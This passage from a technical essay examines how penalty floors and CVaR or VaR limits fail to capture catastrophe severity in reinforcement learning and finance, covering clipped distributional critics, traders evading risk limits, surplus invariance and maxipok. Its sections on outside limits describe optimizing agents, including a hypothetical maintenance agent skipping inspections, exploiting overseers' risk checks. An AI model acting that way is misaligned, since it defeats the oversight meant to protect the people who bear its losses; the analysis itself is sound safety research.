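Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, make use of the definition of CVaR as an average of VaR. Their objective is

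(1 − ω) CVaR_α + ω × (the average of VaR_u for u between 0 and α),

where ω is a number between 0 and 1. The two parts are equal for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. The benefit comes from estimating them differently. For the second part, a network predicts the quantiles of future returns in each situation, and it can learn from all the episodes.

When p is above α, both parts equal M, and an exact quantile gradient would also be zero. But Luo and Delage's derivation uses a smoothed formula, which gives an action more credit the more likely it is to do better than the current quantile. In the two-outcome case, the agent should still be able to learn which actions have a lower p. It would not learn which catastrophes are worse, because the network would be predicting quantiles of clipped returns.

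In Luo and Delage's tests on a maze with α = 10%, the new method quickly settled on the safe path. The standard method failed, and Return Capping earned high returns but did not always learn that path. In a lunar landing task where one side of the ground had noisy rewards, only the new method landed on the other side nearly every time. These comparisons used 20 episodes per update, and Luo and Delage reimplemented the competing methods with a simpler training procedure, so the ranking may not hold in other settings. They also leave open whether their quantile updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary starting point.

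### When the learner creates its own floor

Even if the environment's rewards reflect every loss in full, the learning algorithm can clip it. Distributional methods learn the whole distribution of future returns instead of only the average, which makes them attractive for CVaR. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) introduced an influential one, called C51 when it uses 51 points. It assigns probabilities to evenly spaced returns between a lowest value V_min and a highest value V_max, both chosen in advance.

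After a step with reward r, the algorithm moves each point z to r + γz, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. It replaces any result below V_min with V_min, then divides the probability between the two nearest points in the row. With 51 points from −100 to 0, the points are 2 apart, so the algorithm splits the probability of a return of −33 equally between −34 and −32. Returns of −1,000 and −100 both go to −100. The range therefore creates a penalty floor at M = 100, which applies to the total of future rewards, not to each step separately.

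A badly chosen range could do this in the Guarded Maze. A designer might pick −32 to 16, since an agent that does nothing scores −32 and the target is worth 16. If the short path takes six steps, an agent on it scores below −32 whenever the guard takes more than 42 points, which happens in about 5.4% of episodes. At α = 5%, the whole tail then sits at −32. The learner therefore estimates the short path's CVaR as −32, the same as doing nothing, although its true CVaR is about −66.

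The designer can fix this by widening the range, but the predictions become less precise because the points are further apart. With 51 points, the spacing is about 1 for a range of −32 to 16 and about 4.3 for a range of −200 to 16. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes the same trade-off in a related method that predicts average returns. Its algorithm learns the range, widening it when too much of the target probability falls outside and otherwise keeping it narrow. The learned range matched a fixed one on most continuous-control tasks and did better on several, especially those with a humanoid robot. It may be less reliable for very rare disasters, because the algorithm considers how much probability lies outside the range but not how far outside.

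Some algorithms still use fixed ranges. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) describes one that clips its targets as C51 does. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that C51 often needs a new range when the size of rewards changes, and that later methods therefore switched to quantiles.

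A quantile method fixes the probabilities and learns the return at each one, so it sets no lower limit on returns, but it can still get stuck on a flat tail. In the Guarded Maze, Greenberg and colleagues trained a quantile-based learner to maximize CVaR, and it scored −32, the same as the standard policy gradient. A quantile method can also miss how severe a rare disaster is. With 80 evenly spaced levels, the number Luo and colleagues used in their lunar landing experiments, the lowest level is about 0.6%. A disaster with a probability of 0.1% lies entirely below that level, so making it a thousand times worse would not change any of the 80 quantiles.

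## Can an outside risk limit restrain an agent whose own losses are capped?

An overseer may be able to measure true losses even when the agent's training signal caps them at M. The overseer could then leave the agent's objective unchanged and forbid any policy whose true VaR or CVaR is too high.

When the agent chooses from a fixed list of options, a CVaR limit helps. In the earlier example, option A has a 2% chance of losing 100 and option B has a 1% chance of losing 10,000. At α = 5% their true CVaRs are 40 and 2,000, so a limit of 100 rules out B and the agent has to choose A. A VaR limit would rule out neither option, because both have a VaR of 0.

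The limit doesn't make the agent care about severity, though. If only catastrophes cause losses and p is below α, a CVaR limit of R requires pS/α to be at most R, so it allows a severity of up to

αR/p.

A policy with a 0.01% chance of losing 50,000 has a CVaR of exactly 100. The agent prefers it to A, whose CVaR is 40, because its probability of catastrophe is lower. The limit keeps CVaR from exceeding 100, but within that limit the agent still moves towards rarer and larger catastrophes. This matters most when the agent can also profit from this shift, as financial traders can.

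### Traders who do not bear their worst losses

A trader who ruins a bank loses a job and perhaps a reputation, and other people bear the rest of the loss. The trader has limited liability, as did the assistant with a survival budget in the earlier example. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, ask whether a limit on VaR or CVaR can restrain such a trader. They describe the trader's preferences with an S-shaped utility function, which flattens out for both large gains and large losses. The technical condition is that the trader's dislike of a loss of size x grows no faster than x^η for some η below 1. A penalty floor meets this condition because the dislike stops growing altogether.

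They assume a complete market, in which the trader can buy or sell any payoff that depends on the final state of the market, in any quantity, at a fixed price. They also assume that the ratio of an event's price to its true probability has no upper limit, where an event's price is the cost of a contract that pays 1 if the event happens.

Under these assumptions, they prove that the trader can bring expected utility arbitrarily close to the highest value their utility function allows, with or without a CVaR limit. The result also covers VaR, because VaR is never larger than CVaR at the same α. *Rogue traders versus value-at-risk and expected shortfall* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2018) presents the result to practitioners for the Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of a stock and its options.

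Suppose an event has a true probability of one in a million and a price of one in a thousand. The trader promises to pay 50,000 if it happens. At α = 5%, the CVaR of that promise is 50,000 × 0.000001 / 0.05 = 1. If the limit is 1, the trader can make the promise and collect 50,000 × 0.001 = 50. Rarer events with higher ratios bring in more:

| True probability | Price | Ratio | Largest promise | Premium |
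|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 50,000 | 2,000 | 5 million | 100 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2.5 million | 4,000 | 500 million | 200 |

The premium is αR times the ratio, so if the ratio has no upper limit, neither does the premium.

These figures make the limit look more effective than it is, because they leave the premium out of the CVaR. If the trader keeps the premium of 50, it offsets losses throughout the tail, and the CVaR of the whole position is 1 − 50 = −49. Ten such contracts have a CVaR of −490. Each added contract lowers the CVaR further, so the limit never binds.

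The proof uses a payoff with two levels, a fixed gain g almost always and a huge loss in an event of probability ε. The loss is as large as the limit permits, which is

(αR + (α − ε)g)/ε.

With g = 50 and ε at one in a million, the permitted loss is about 2.55 million. If the trader's dislike of a loss grows with its square root, the disaster subtracts about 0.0016 from the trader's expected utility. With ε at one in 100 million, the permitted loss is a hundred times larger, about 255 million, but the disaster subtracts only a tenth as much, about 0.00016.

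Selling these contracts is profitable on average, since the trader collects 50 for a promise with an expected cost of 0.05. CVaR is never below the average loss, so a CVaR limit at least caps the average loss. The trades look bad only to someone for whom doubling a loss makes it more than twice as bad, as is presumably true of a bank's depositors. Basak and Shapiro found a related problem with VaR limits in 2001. Such a limit can lead even a risk-averse investor to lose more when a large loss occurs.

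### How unusual does the market have to be?

Armstrong and Brigo acknowledge that the assumption of a complete market is unrealistic. In *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2020), they drop it and look for the exact condition under which a limit fails. They consider the worst case for an overseer, a trader who cares only about average gains and ignores losses. A limit based on CVaR, or on any other coherent measure, fails to restrain this trader exactly when the market contains what they call a ρ-arbitrage, a portfolio that costs nothing, has a measured risk of zero or less, and has some chance of a profit.

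Doubling a position doubles its CVaR, so a portfolio with a CVaR of zero or less stays at zero or less however much of it the trader holds. *ρ-arbitrage and ρ-consistent pricing for star-shaped risk measures* (2022) defines a property that would prevent this, called strong sensitivity to large losses, which means that scaling up any position that can lose money eventually makes it unacceptable. CVaR lacks this property in general, but *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024) points out that CVaR can have it on a restricted set of positions, when every available portfolio that costs nothing has a positive CVaR.

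Armstrong and Brigo show that in a complete market, the limit fails if and only if the ratio of price to probability reaches 1/α somewhere (apart from an adjustment for interest). At α = 5% the threshold is 20, and the first contract in the table far exceeds it with a ratio of 1,000. Lowering α to 1% raises the threshold only to 100.

In the Black–Scholes model, the ratio passes every such threshold as long as the stock's expected return differs from the interest rate, but it may do so only for very unlikely events. Suppose a stock has an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 25%, and the interest rate is zero. For a one-year contract that pays out if the stock crashes, the ratio reaches 20 only if a crash means a fall of about 69% or more. The model gives such a fall a probability of about one in 6 million. Few risk managers would trust a probability that small, and if the true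 probability were twenty times higher, the opportunity would disappear.

Armstrong and Brigo also study a market where the limit does restrain the trader. If all available assets have normally distributed returns and the trader cannot buy or sell options on them, a CVaR limit at α = 1% fails only when the best portfolio's Sharpe ratio is at least 2.665. (The Sharpe ratio is the expected return above the interest rate, divided by the standard deviation.) They consider such a ratio unrealistic for horizons of a year or less. The trader in this market cannot take on the risk of a rare loss separately from ordinary ups and downs.

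To test a realistic case, they took quoted prices for S&P 500 options on five days in February 2014 and searched for portfolios that would defeat a CVaR limit. They used two probability models, one fitted to past returns and one fitted to the option prices. The smallest α at which the limit failed was below 0.4% in every case, and often below 0.01%. A limit at 5% or 1% would therefore have failed on all five days under both models.

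These numbers need caution, partly because simulation error in the far tail is large. Two simulations of the same model for 10 February gave a smallest α of below 0.01% and of 0.19%. The model fitted to option prices should have left almost no gap between prices and probabilities, so the portfolios found under it seem to exploit imperfections in the fit. Armstrong and Brigo stress that the answer depends heavily on the probability model a risk manager selects. They also assume that the trader can deal in any quantity at the quoted prices.

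### Checking the limit all the time

So far the overseer has checked only the final outcome of the trader's strategy. Banks usually check positions at least daily. *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) studies a limit that applies at every moment. The overseer calculates the risk over a short period, such as the next 30 trading days, assuming the trader's holding stays the same.

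If the trader can hold only a stock and a risk-free bond, this limit works whenever the stock's Sharpe ratio is below a threshold. For CVaR and an interest rate of zero, the threshold is

c_α/√Δ,

where Δ is the length of the window in years and c_α is the CVaR of a standard normal variable, about 2.67 at α = 1%. With a 30-day window the threshold is about 7.7, while the stock in their numerical example has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6. The size of the limit, R, does not affect whether it works in this sense.

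Armstrong and colleagues prove that a working risk limit is equivalent to a limit on the size of the position. The limit works because it caps how much stock the trader can hold. In their example, with R = 1, the cap is about 4.7. To imitate a contract on a rare event by trading the stock, the trader would need enormous holdings when the price is close to the trigger and little time remains, and the cap rules these out.

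The limit "works" only in the sense that it lowers the utility the trader can reach from some levels of wealth. The trader still doesn't care how severe a loss is, and in the numerical examples takes the largest position allowed whenever the portfolio is losing money. R matters a great deal to the bank. When R exceeded about 130% of the starting capital, a risk-averse manager would have been better off if the trader had left the money in cash.

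The protection disappears if the trader can also deal in options and other derivatives. The trader can then buy a contract that is well within the limit and, if market moves bring it close to the limit, replace it with another that is well within it. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the trader can do this with only a finite number of replacements. Frequent checks therefore help when the overseer can restrict what the agent holds, but not when a single contract can carry the risk of the entire catastrophic loss.

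### Limits that weight large losses more heavily

Armstrong and Brigo propose the same remedy in all four of these papers, including the one with Tse: a limit on expected concave utility. Concave here means that the penalty on a loss grows faster than the loss itself. A simple version limits

E[max(L, 0)^γ], with γ > 1,

where L is the true loss. Gains don't enter the formula, so a premium cannot offset a disaster.

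With γ = 2, a limit of 2,500 allows a promise of 50,000 on the one-in-a-million event, the same as under the CVaR limit. For the two rarer events in the table, it allows promises of 500,000 and 5 million instead of 5 million and 500 million. The three premiums are then 50, 10 and 2, compared with 50, 100 and 200 under the CVaR limit, so the trader now earns less by moving to rarer and larger disasters.

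An outside risk limit can restrain an agent whose own losses are capped if the ratio of price to probability does not rise too fast. Suppose the overseer weighs losses by their size raised to the power γ. Armstrong and Brigo show that, in a complete market, a limit on the overseer's expected utility binds on a trader with limited liability if the ratio, raised to the power γ/(γ − 1), has a finite average under the true probabilities. They assume that money alone cannot bring the trader to the highest possible utility. For γ = 2, the average squared ratio must be finite. In the Black–Scholes model, the condition holds for every γ above 1, so even a mild extra weight on large losses is enough. When the condition holds, any series of strategies that raises the trader's expected utility without bound also lowers the overseer's without bound, so a floor on the overseer's expected utility restrains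 the trader.

Armstrong and Brigo prove that, in a market with finitely many assets and no gap between buying and selling prices, such a limit fails only if there is a true arbitrage, a chance of profit with no chance of loss. The result covers any concave utility whose penalty eventually outgrows every multiple of the loss, including the exponential utility behind entropic risk. With θ = 0.001, the promise of 50,000 has an entropic risk of about 36,184, compared with a CVaR of 1.

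### Tests that ignore the owners' surplus

CVaR counts gains in the tail, so a premium can offset a disaster. Koch-Medina, Moreno-Bromberg and Munari (2014), in *Capital adequacy tests and limited liability of financial institutions*, object to this because a firm's creditors bear any shortfall, while its owners keep any surplus left after it has paid its debts. They argue that whether a firm passes a regulator's test should therefore depend only on its possible shortfalls, a property they call surplus invariance.

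CVaR fails this requirement. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance of falling short by 1,000 and otherwise has a surplus of g. At α = 5%, its CVaR is (0.01 × 1,000 − 0.04g)/0.05, which is zero or less once g reaches 250. The firm passes if its owners stand to gain enough, even though the creditors' position is unchanged. VaR satisfies the requirement because passing a VaR test depends only on whether the probability of a shortfall is at most α.

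He and Peng (2018) prove in *Surplus-Invariant, Law-Invariant, and Conic Acceptance Sets* that, apart from technical details, the test must be a VaR test if the regulator also wants two common properties. The test should depend only on the distribution of outcomes, and multiplying all of a firm's outcomes by the same positive number should not change the result. A VaR test sets a maximum probability of default and ignores how large the default is.

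Severity drops out because scaling a firm's outcomes doesn't change whether it passes. If a firm with a 3% chance of falling short by 1 passes, then multiplying all its outcomes by a million gives a firm with a 3% chance of falling short by a million, which must pass too. For a firm whose shortfalls vary in size, He and Peng first shrink its outcomes until every shortfall is smaller than one the test already accepts, then scale them back up.

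Here, indifference to scale removes the same information about severity that a penalty floor would, even though the regulator has the true, unclipped losses.

The regulator can make its test sensitive to the severity of losses if it lets scaling a position up or down change whether the position passes. Many tests then become available, as He and Peng note. Koch-Medina and colleagues give one family, which limits the average of a convex function of the shortfall, such as its square. Armstrong and Brigo recommend essentially the same limit, although they started from traders' behaviour rather than creditors' interests.

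### From traders to trained agents

The theorems about traders apply most directly to a trained agent that trades derivatives, sells insurance or can commit its owner to contracts. Such an agent can choose how rare and how large its disasters are, and other people will pay it to take them on. A warehouse robot has a limited set of hazards, and nobody pays it more and more to accept less likely ones. As with options A and B, a CVaR limit on the robot's true losses should exclude the worst policies without making the robot prefer milder catastrophes when it chooses among the rest.

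Gains can offset disasters even without a market. Suppose a maintenance agent saves 50 each time it skips an inspection, and each skipped inspection adds a separate one-in-a-million chance of a loss of 50,000. If the overseer applies the CVaR limit to losses minus savings, each skipped inspection lowers the CVaR by at least 49, so the agent never reaches the limit. If the overseer applies it to losses alone, each skipped inspection raises the CVaR by about 1, so the agent can skip about ten under a limit of 10. Safe reinforcement learning already prevents this offset by keeping costs separate from rewards, provided that the costs record the true size of the harm.

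The theorems also assume that the overseer knows the true probabilities. An overseer of a trained agent usually has to estimate them from test runs, and 1,000 runs have only about a 0.1% chance of including a one-in-a-million event. If the event doesn't appear, the estimated CVaR and the estimated average squared loss both omit it. To apply a limit that weights large losses more heavily, the overseer therefore needs another source of information about rare disasters, such as a model of how they happen.

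## When is it reasonable to treat all catastrophes alike?

In the earlier examples, the agent chooses badly because the true loss keeps growing after the recorded penalty stops. Some true losses also stop growing, and for those a floor is accurate. Designers can also defend a floor by arguing that unlimited penalties give extremely small probabilities too much influence, or that nobody can measure severity well enough to use it.

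### Losses that stop growing

If the law cancels a bankrupt investor's debts, owing ten million is no worse for the investor than owing ten thousand. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed the safety-first rule for investors who want above all to avoid such a disaster. The rule sets a disaster level d and selects the portfolio least likely to end below it. *Comment* (1974) contrasts this aim of economic survival with the aim of Harry Markowitz's better-known theory, maximizing expected utility.

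Calculating that probability requires the whole distribution of returns. Roy minimized a rough upper limit on it instead, as Pav explains in *Safety Third* (2015). For a portfolio with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the limit is

σ²/(μ − d)²,

so the investor looks for the portfolio whose mean is the most standard deviations above the disaster level. With a mean return of 8%, a standard deviation of 6% and a disaster level of −10%, the distance is three standard deviations and the limit is about 11%. If returns are normally distributed, the actual probability is only about 0.1%.

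Levy and Sarnat (1972), in *Safety First*, connected Roy's rule to expected utility. The link takes one line. Let utility be 1 if final wealth W is at least d, and 0 otherwise. Expected utility is then

1 × P(W ≥ d) + 0 × P(W < d) = 1 − P(W < d),

so maximizing it means minimizing the probability of disaster. This is the two-outcome case from earlier, with a utility of 0 in place of a loss of M. Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, warned that someone who maximizes expected utility cannot generally also maximize the probability of a gain. A step function makes two such goals coincide, but only for an investor who gets nothing from extra wealth above d either. A penalty floor is less extreme, since it ignores differences only on the bad side.

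Collins and Gbur (1991), in *Risk Analysis for Proprietors with Limited Liability*, apply a one-sided floor of this kind to American farmers. Bankruptcy law and welfare payments keep a farmer's effective wealth from falling below some amount b. They show that cutting off the distribution of wealth at b gives the same expected utility as making the utility function flat below b. In their example, b is $10,000, and three farmers each have an expected income of $40,000 with a standard deviation of $25,000.

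| Farmer | Starting wealth | Risk aversion | Rule that approximates the farmer's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | 0.0001 | Trade mean wealth against its variance |
| B | $15,000 | 0.001 | Minimize the probability of falling below b |
| C | $15,000 | 0.0001 | Neither |

Farmer A is more than 21 standard deviations from bankruptcy and can ignore it. Farmer B, who is close to bankruptcy and very risk-averse, behaves almost exactly as Roy recommended. Farmer C is equally close to bankruptcy but still cares how wealth varies above b.

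The farmers' own losses do stop at the floor, but their creditors absorb the debt beyond it. If farmer B ends up $2 million short instead of $20,000 short, the creditors lose a hundred times as much while B is no worse off. A signal based on the farmer's wealth would therefore badly mismeasure the total harm, even though it would be accurate for the farmer.

Treating all catastrophes alike affects which insurance a person chooses. *Optimal Insurance to Minimize the Probability of Ruin* (2020) finds that a policyholder who cares only about avoiding ruin faces a problem equivalent to minimizing VaR. According to the paper, her best contract is likely to be limited deductible insurance, which pays the part of a loss above a deductible, up to a maximum. Cover for the very largest losses costs money that she can use to prevent more likely kinds of ruin. If the losses are damages she owes to other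 people, those people bear whatever the policy doesn't cover.

Jansen, Koedijk and de Vries (2000), in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk*, study a safety-first investor who maximizes expected return subject to a limit on downside risk. They model extreme returns with a method designed for fat tails, where extreme losses are much more common than under a normal distribution. If the limit is on VaR, as in earlier work that they cite, it restricts how often losses pass a threshold but not how far they go beyond it. Fat tails are where such a limit misses the most. In a common model, the chance of a loss above x falls in proportion to x^(−a), and the average loss beyond a threshold M is

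M × a/(a − 1).

The average loss among those that pass the threshold M is 1.5M if a is 3 and 3M if a is 1.5. Suppose M = 100 and two portfolios have negligible ordinary losses. The first passes the threshold 2% of the time with a = 3, and the second 1.5% of the time with a = 1.5. The second looks safer if we count only how often losses pass the threshold, but its true CVaR at α = 5% is 90, against 60 for the first. An analyst who has fitted this tail model to estimate the probability already has an estimate of the severity.

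An agent can give survival special importance and still treat larger catastrophes as worse. Arzac's *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (1974) considers an investor who cares about expected wealth and the probability of ruin and who accepts the axioms of expected utility. It shows that this investor's utility must be linear in wealth, with a sudden drop at the survival level, and that utility keeps falling as wealth drops further below that level. In terms of losses, the penalty for a catastrophe is S + k, where k is a fixed extra amount. In the earlier choice between a 2% chance of losing 100 (option A) and a 1% chance of losing 10,000 (option B), an agent that minimizes the average penalty chooses A if k is below 9,800. With a larger k it chooses B, because B's lower probability of catastrophe then outweighs its greater severity.

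People seem to fall between these two positions. In *The safety first expected utility model*, Levy and Levy (2009) found experimentally that safety first plays a crucial role in people's choices but cannot explain them on its own. They propose combining it with expected utility.

*Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) defends treating failure separately without relying on preferences. It argues that earlier theories, including Roy's, assume that survival comes first. It claims that irreversible failure makes the evaluation of a policy ill-posed unless the analyst separates the chance of continuing from performance. This is a reason to report p separately, but it doesn't justify ignoring what a failure does to everyone who is still there afterwards.

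### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If losses have no limit, one very unlikely disaster can outweigh everything else. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10¹⁵ contributes 20,000 to CVaR at α = 5%. An agent that trusted this estimate would accept a sure loss of nearly 20,000 to remove the risk, even though no realistic amount of testing could distinguish one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion.

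The same problem arises in the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its average payout is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. *Catastrophical Risk* (2002) describes bounded utility as the standard way to avoid the paradox, but notes that a logarithmic utility function also gives this game a finite value. Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, however, so the problem returns if the prizes grow fast enough.

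Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard the choice is. Someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for a 0.1% cut in the probability that the ticket works. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person is almost certain to die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has one of three unattractive implications. If the theory is reckless, a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any sure good. If it is timid, at some point no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. Otherwise, "better than" is not transitive.

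A theory that ranks options by expected value is timid exactly when value has an upper bound. For negative outcomes, timidity requires a lower bound, which a penalty floor provides. Once a disaster is bad enough, a negatively timid agent will accept any increase in its size in exchange for a slight drop in its probability. With a floor, this happens at every loss of M or more, because a disaster with probability q then contributes qM to the average whatever its size.

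So the devil can make the reverse offer and cut the chance of a disaster by 0.1% if the agent lets the disaster become ten times worse. If the agent starts with option A and a floor of 100, three trades reduce the chance from 2% to 1.994% and increase the loss from 100 to 100,000. The agent approves each trade because it lowers the clipped CVaR, which falls from 40 to 39.88 over the three trades, while the true CVaR rises to about 39,880.

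Beckstead and Thomas also find that negative timidity leads to extreme risk-seeking among very bad outcomes. Suppose an agent that clips losses at M = 100 can either lose 200 for certain or take a gamble with a 99% chance of losing a million and a 1% chance of losing 90. The average clipped loss is 100 for the certain loss and 99.9 for the gamble, so a risk-neutral agent gambles. An agent that minimizes CVaR at α = 5% is indifferent.

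Clipping can also lead an agent to ignore harm that it adds to a catastrophe it cannot prevent. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an earthquake that causes a loss of 100 whatever the agent does, and the training signal clips the total loss at 100. One policy adds a 0.001% chance of losing 100 at some other time. A second policy adds a loss of 10,000 whenever the earthquake strikes, but this doesn't change the clipped loss, because the earthquake alone already reaches the limit. The clipped CVaRs are 20.02 and 20, so the agent picks the second policy, although that policy adds 100,000 times more harm on average.

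Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments count especially heavily against negative timidity, since extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. They also take seriously the problems with the alternative, recklessness. It makes a St Petersburg game with losses instead of prizes worse than any of its possible results, which seems absurd. With a few weak assumptions, it also makes any chance of an infinite loss worse than any certain finite loss. Uncertainty about the right theory doesn't help much. If a designer gives 99% credence to a capped loss and 1% to an uncapped one, and averages the two, a large enough disaster still dominates the average.

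A third option is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but then a tiny change in a probability near the threshold can change the choice. VaR has the same problem when the probability of catastrophe is near α.

The argument from tiny probabilities supports a bound, but the bound can be very high. Suppose a designer never wants the agent to accept a sure loss of more than 1 to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk. At α = 5%, this requires pM/α to be at most 1, so M can be as high as 50 billion. With that floor, the agent would still rank options A and B correctly. A floor of 100 is half a billion times tighter than the argument requires.

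### Severity is hard to estimate

An estimate of average severity is much less stable than an estimate of p. Suppose 10,000 test runs include 100 catastrophes, of which 99 have a loss of 100 and one has a loss of 100,000. The average severity is 1,099. If that one run had ended harmlessly, the average would have been 100, while the estimate of p would have changed only from 1% to 0.99%. Similarly, a single enormous penalty during training can undo a lot of learning. DQN clips rewards for much the same reason.

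These are good reasons not to feed raw loss estimates into training, but they don't show that a designer should record only one level of severity. Suppose a scale has levels of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and an evaluator places option B's disaster one level too low, at 1,000. B's estimated CVaR is then 200 instead of 2,000, but this is still well above A's 40, so the agent makes the right choice, whereas with a single level it would always make the wrong one.

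Using a single level of harm doesn't avoid measurement error either. When GPT-5 graded responses for Hu, Wei and Atluri, it missed harm altogether more often than it assigned the wrong level, and it would have missed the same cases if it had been giving yes-or-no labels.

Training stability limits the largest penalty, but the designer can still penalize worse catastrophes more heavily within that limit. If training can tolerate penalties up to 100, the designer can divide every loss by 100, so that losses of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 become penalties of 1, 10 and 100. But an ordinary loss of 5 then becomes 0.05, and the agent may have trouble learning from it. A designer who cares mainly about ordinary performance, and expects catastrophes to be similar in size, could reasonably give them all the same penalty.

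### A two-valued view of the long-term future

Philosophers have had the same dispute about the future of humanity. Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Followed strictly, maxipok is Roy's rule applied to humanity's survival and potential instead of an investor's wealth.

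MacAskill and Assadi argue against the rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They split an action's effect on the expected value of the future into two parts,

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, with subscript 1 for the action and 0 for the status quo. In one example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by terrorists from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would permanently reduce the value of the future by 5%. If the future is otherwise worth 1, the lower risk adds 0.01 and the authoritarian control subtracts 0.05. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice because only the change in P counts.

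Maxipok makes this mistake because it ignores differences among outcomes that are not catastrophes. A penalty floor alone would not cause it. If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and the authoritarian future as a loss of 0.05, a risk-neutral agent with a floor at 1 rejects the government. An agent that minimizes CVaR accepts it whenever α is below 20%, because it gives the 1% risk extra weight.

Another of their examples, "Common-sense Infernotopia", involves catastrophes that differ in severity. The resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. A technology would make this future ten times larger with probability 1 − p, and would end civilization painlessly first with probability p. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, using the technology is right only when p is above 0.9. (MacAskill and Assadi give the condition as p below 0.1, which fits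 only if p is the chance of the larger hell.) With a floor at the original Infernotopia, the larger hell counts as no worse, so an agent would use the technology at any p above zero. Maxipok ranks using it and not using it equally, because a painless end is an existential catastrophe too.

A two-valued rule would be nearly right if every future were either close to worthless or extremely good. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and examine three arguments for it. The first is that surviving societies might all converge on something close to the best society, but a dictator might never learn what is good, or might not care. The second is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than nearly any other, though they are agnostic about this. The third is that value might have an upper limit that most surviving societies would come close to.

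They reply that badness, unlike goodness in the last argument, has no limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously. They add that with about 10²² star systems within reach, the worst possible future could then be so bad that even a minuscule chance of it would make human survival bad in expectation. But this conclusion depends on the reckless reasoning Beckstead and Thomas warn about. That dependence makes a very distant floor more attractive, even if it doesn't justify placing extinction and Infernotopia at the same level.

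Two further objections apply no matter how good the best futures are. Groups with different values might divide up space, so the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes. Someone unsure whether futures fall into two groups should also usually expect a spread of outcomes between them. MacAskill and Assadi also think that permanent decisions about institutions or values are at least as likely this century as extinction, so avoiding catastrophe is not the only way to have a lasting effect.

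Critics reply that maxipok is a heuristic and should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other simple rules. On this view, MacAskill and Assadi refute a stricter principle than Bostrom held. Critics also suggest a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent changes for the worse would destroy over 90% of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes anyway. If very many groups divided up space, their differences might average out, which would make surviving futures more alike. In practice, rival governments can also agree not to end the world more easily than they can agree on what kind of future to build.

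The first and last of these replies persuasively defend maxipok as a rule for people. A person can drop a rule of thumb when a case like the world government comes up, but an agent trained on a two-valued signal has no other information to use. Optimization also tends to find the cases where the rule and the true losses disagree.

### A test for a floor

A floor is harmless if no policy available to the agent can cause a true loss above M. It is also harmless if all losses that reach the floor are equal and M equals that loss. If those losses are all 10,000 but M is 100, the agent ranks catastrophes correctly against each other but gives up too little ordinary performance to avoid them.

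Real catastrophes are rarely exactly equal, but treating them alike causes little error when their losses are similar. Suppose that only catastrophes cause losses, that p is below α, and that every catastrophe has a true loss between M and cM. The agent chooses policy 1 over policy 2 when p₁ is smaller than p₂. The true CVaR of policy 1 is at most p₁cM/α, and that of policy 2 is at least p₂M/α, so the chosen policy's CVaR is less than c times the alternative's. If losses differ by at most 20%, the chosen policy's CVaR is less than 20% above the alternative's, but if they differ by a factor of 100, as A and B do, it can be nearly 100 times as high.

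The true loss in this test has to include the losses of everyone affected, and the available policies have to include any that the agent could discover later. A floor at the price of a delivery drone passes the test if the drone can fly only over open water, where the worst crash destroys one drone. It fails if the drone can also fly over a town, where a crash could injure people.

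## What restores sensitivity to severity?

Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of losing 100, another has a 1% chance of losing 10,000, and neither loses anything otherwise. Clipping losses at M = 100 gives both policies the same loss distribution, so no risk measure based on that distribution can distinguish the policies. More training runs don't help, because they only improve the estimate of that same distribution.

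A risk measure can respond to severity only if the training signal distinguishes larger catastrophes from smaller ones. Some proposed fixes change the signal so that it does. Others change the risk measure or how it is estimated, and these work only if the signal already makes that distinction.

### Raising the floor

The most direct repair is to set M above any loss that could plausibly occur. Take again option A, with a 2% chance of losing 100, and option B, with a 1% chance of losing 10,000. For any floor between 100 and 10,000, the clipped CVaR at α = 5% is 40 for A and 0.01 × M/0.05, or M/5, for B. The agent switches from B to A when M passes 200. In general, the switch happens at

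M = S_A × p_A/p_B,

so a rarer disaster needs a higher floor. If B's probability were 0.1%, M would have to exceed 2,000. With entropic risk at θ = 0.05, a floor of about 114 is enough for the original pair, because the exponential gives so much weight to the extra 14.

A floor of 201 would correct the choice between A and B, but that isn't enough to make it a good floor. B's clipped CVaR would be 40.2 instead of 2,000, so if A were unavailable, the agent would accept B rather than a certain loss of 41. The agent would also still ignore any difference between B's disaster and larger ones.

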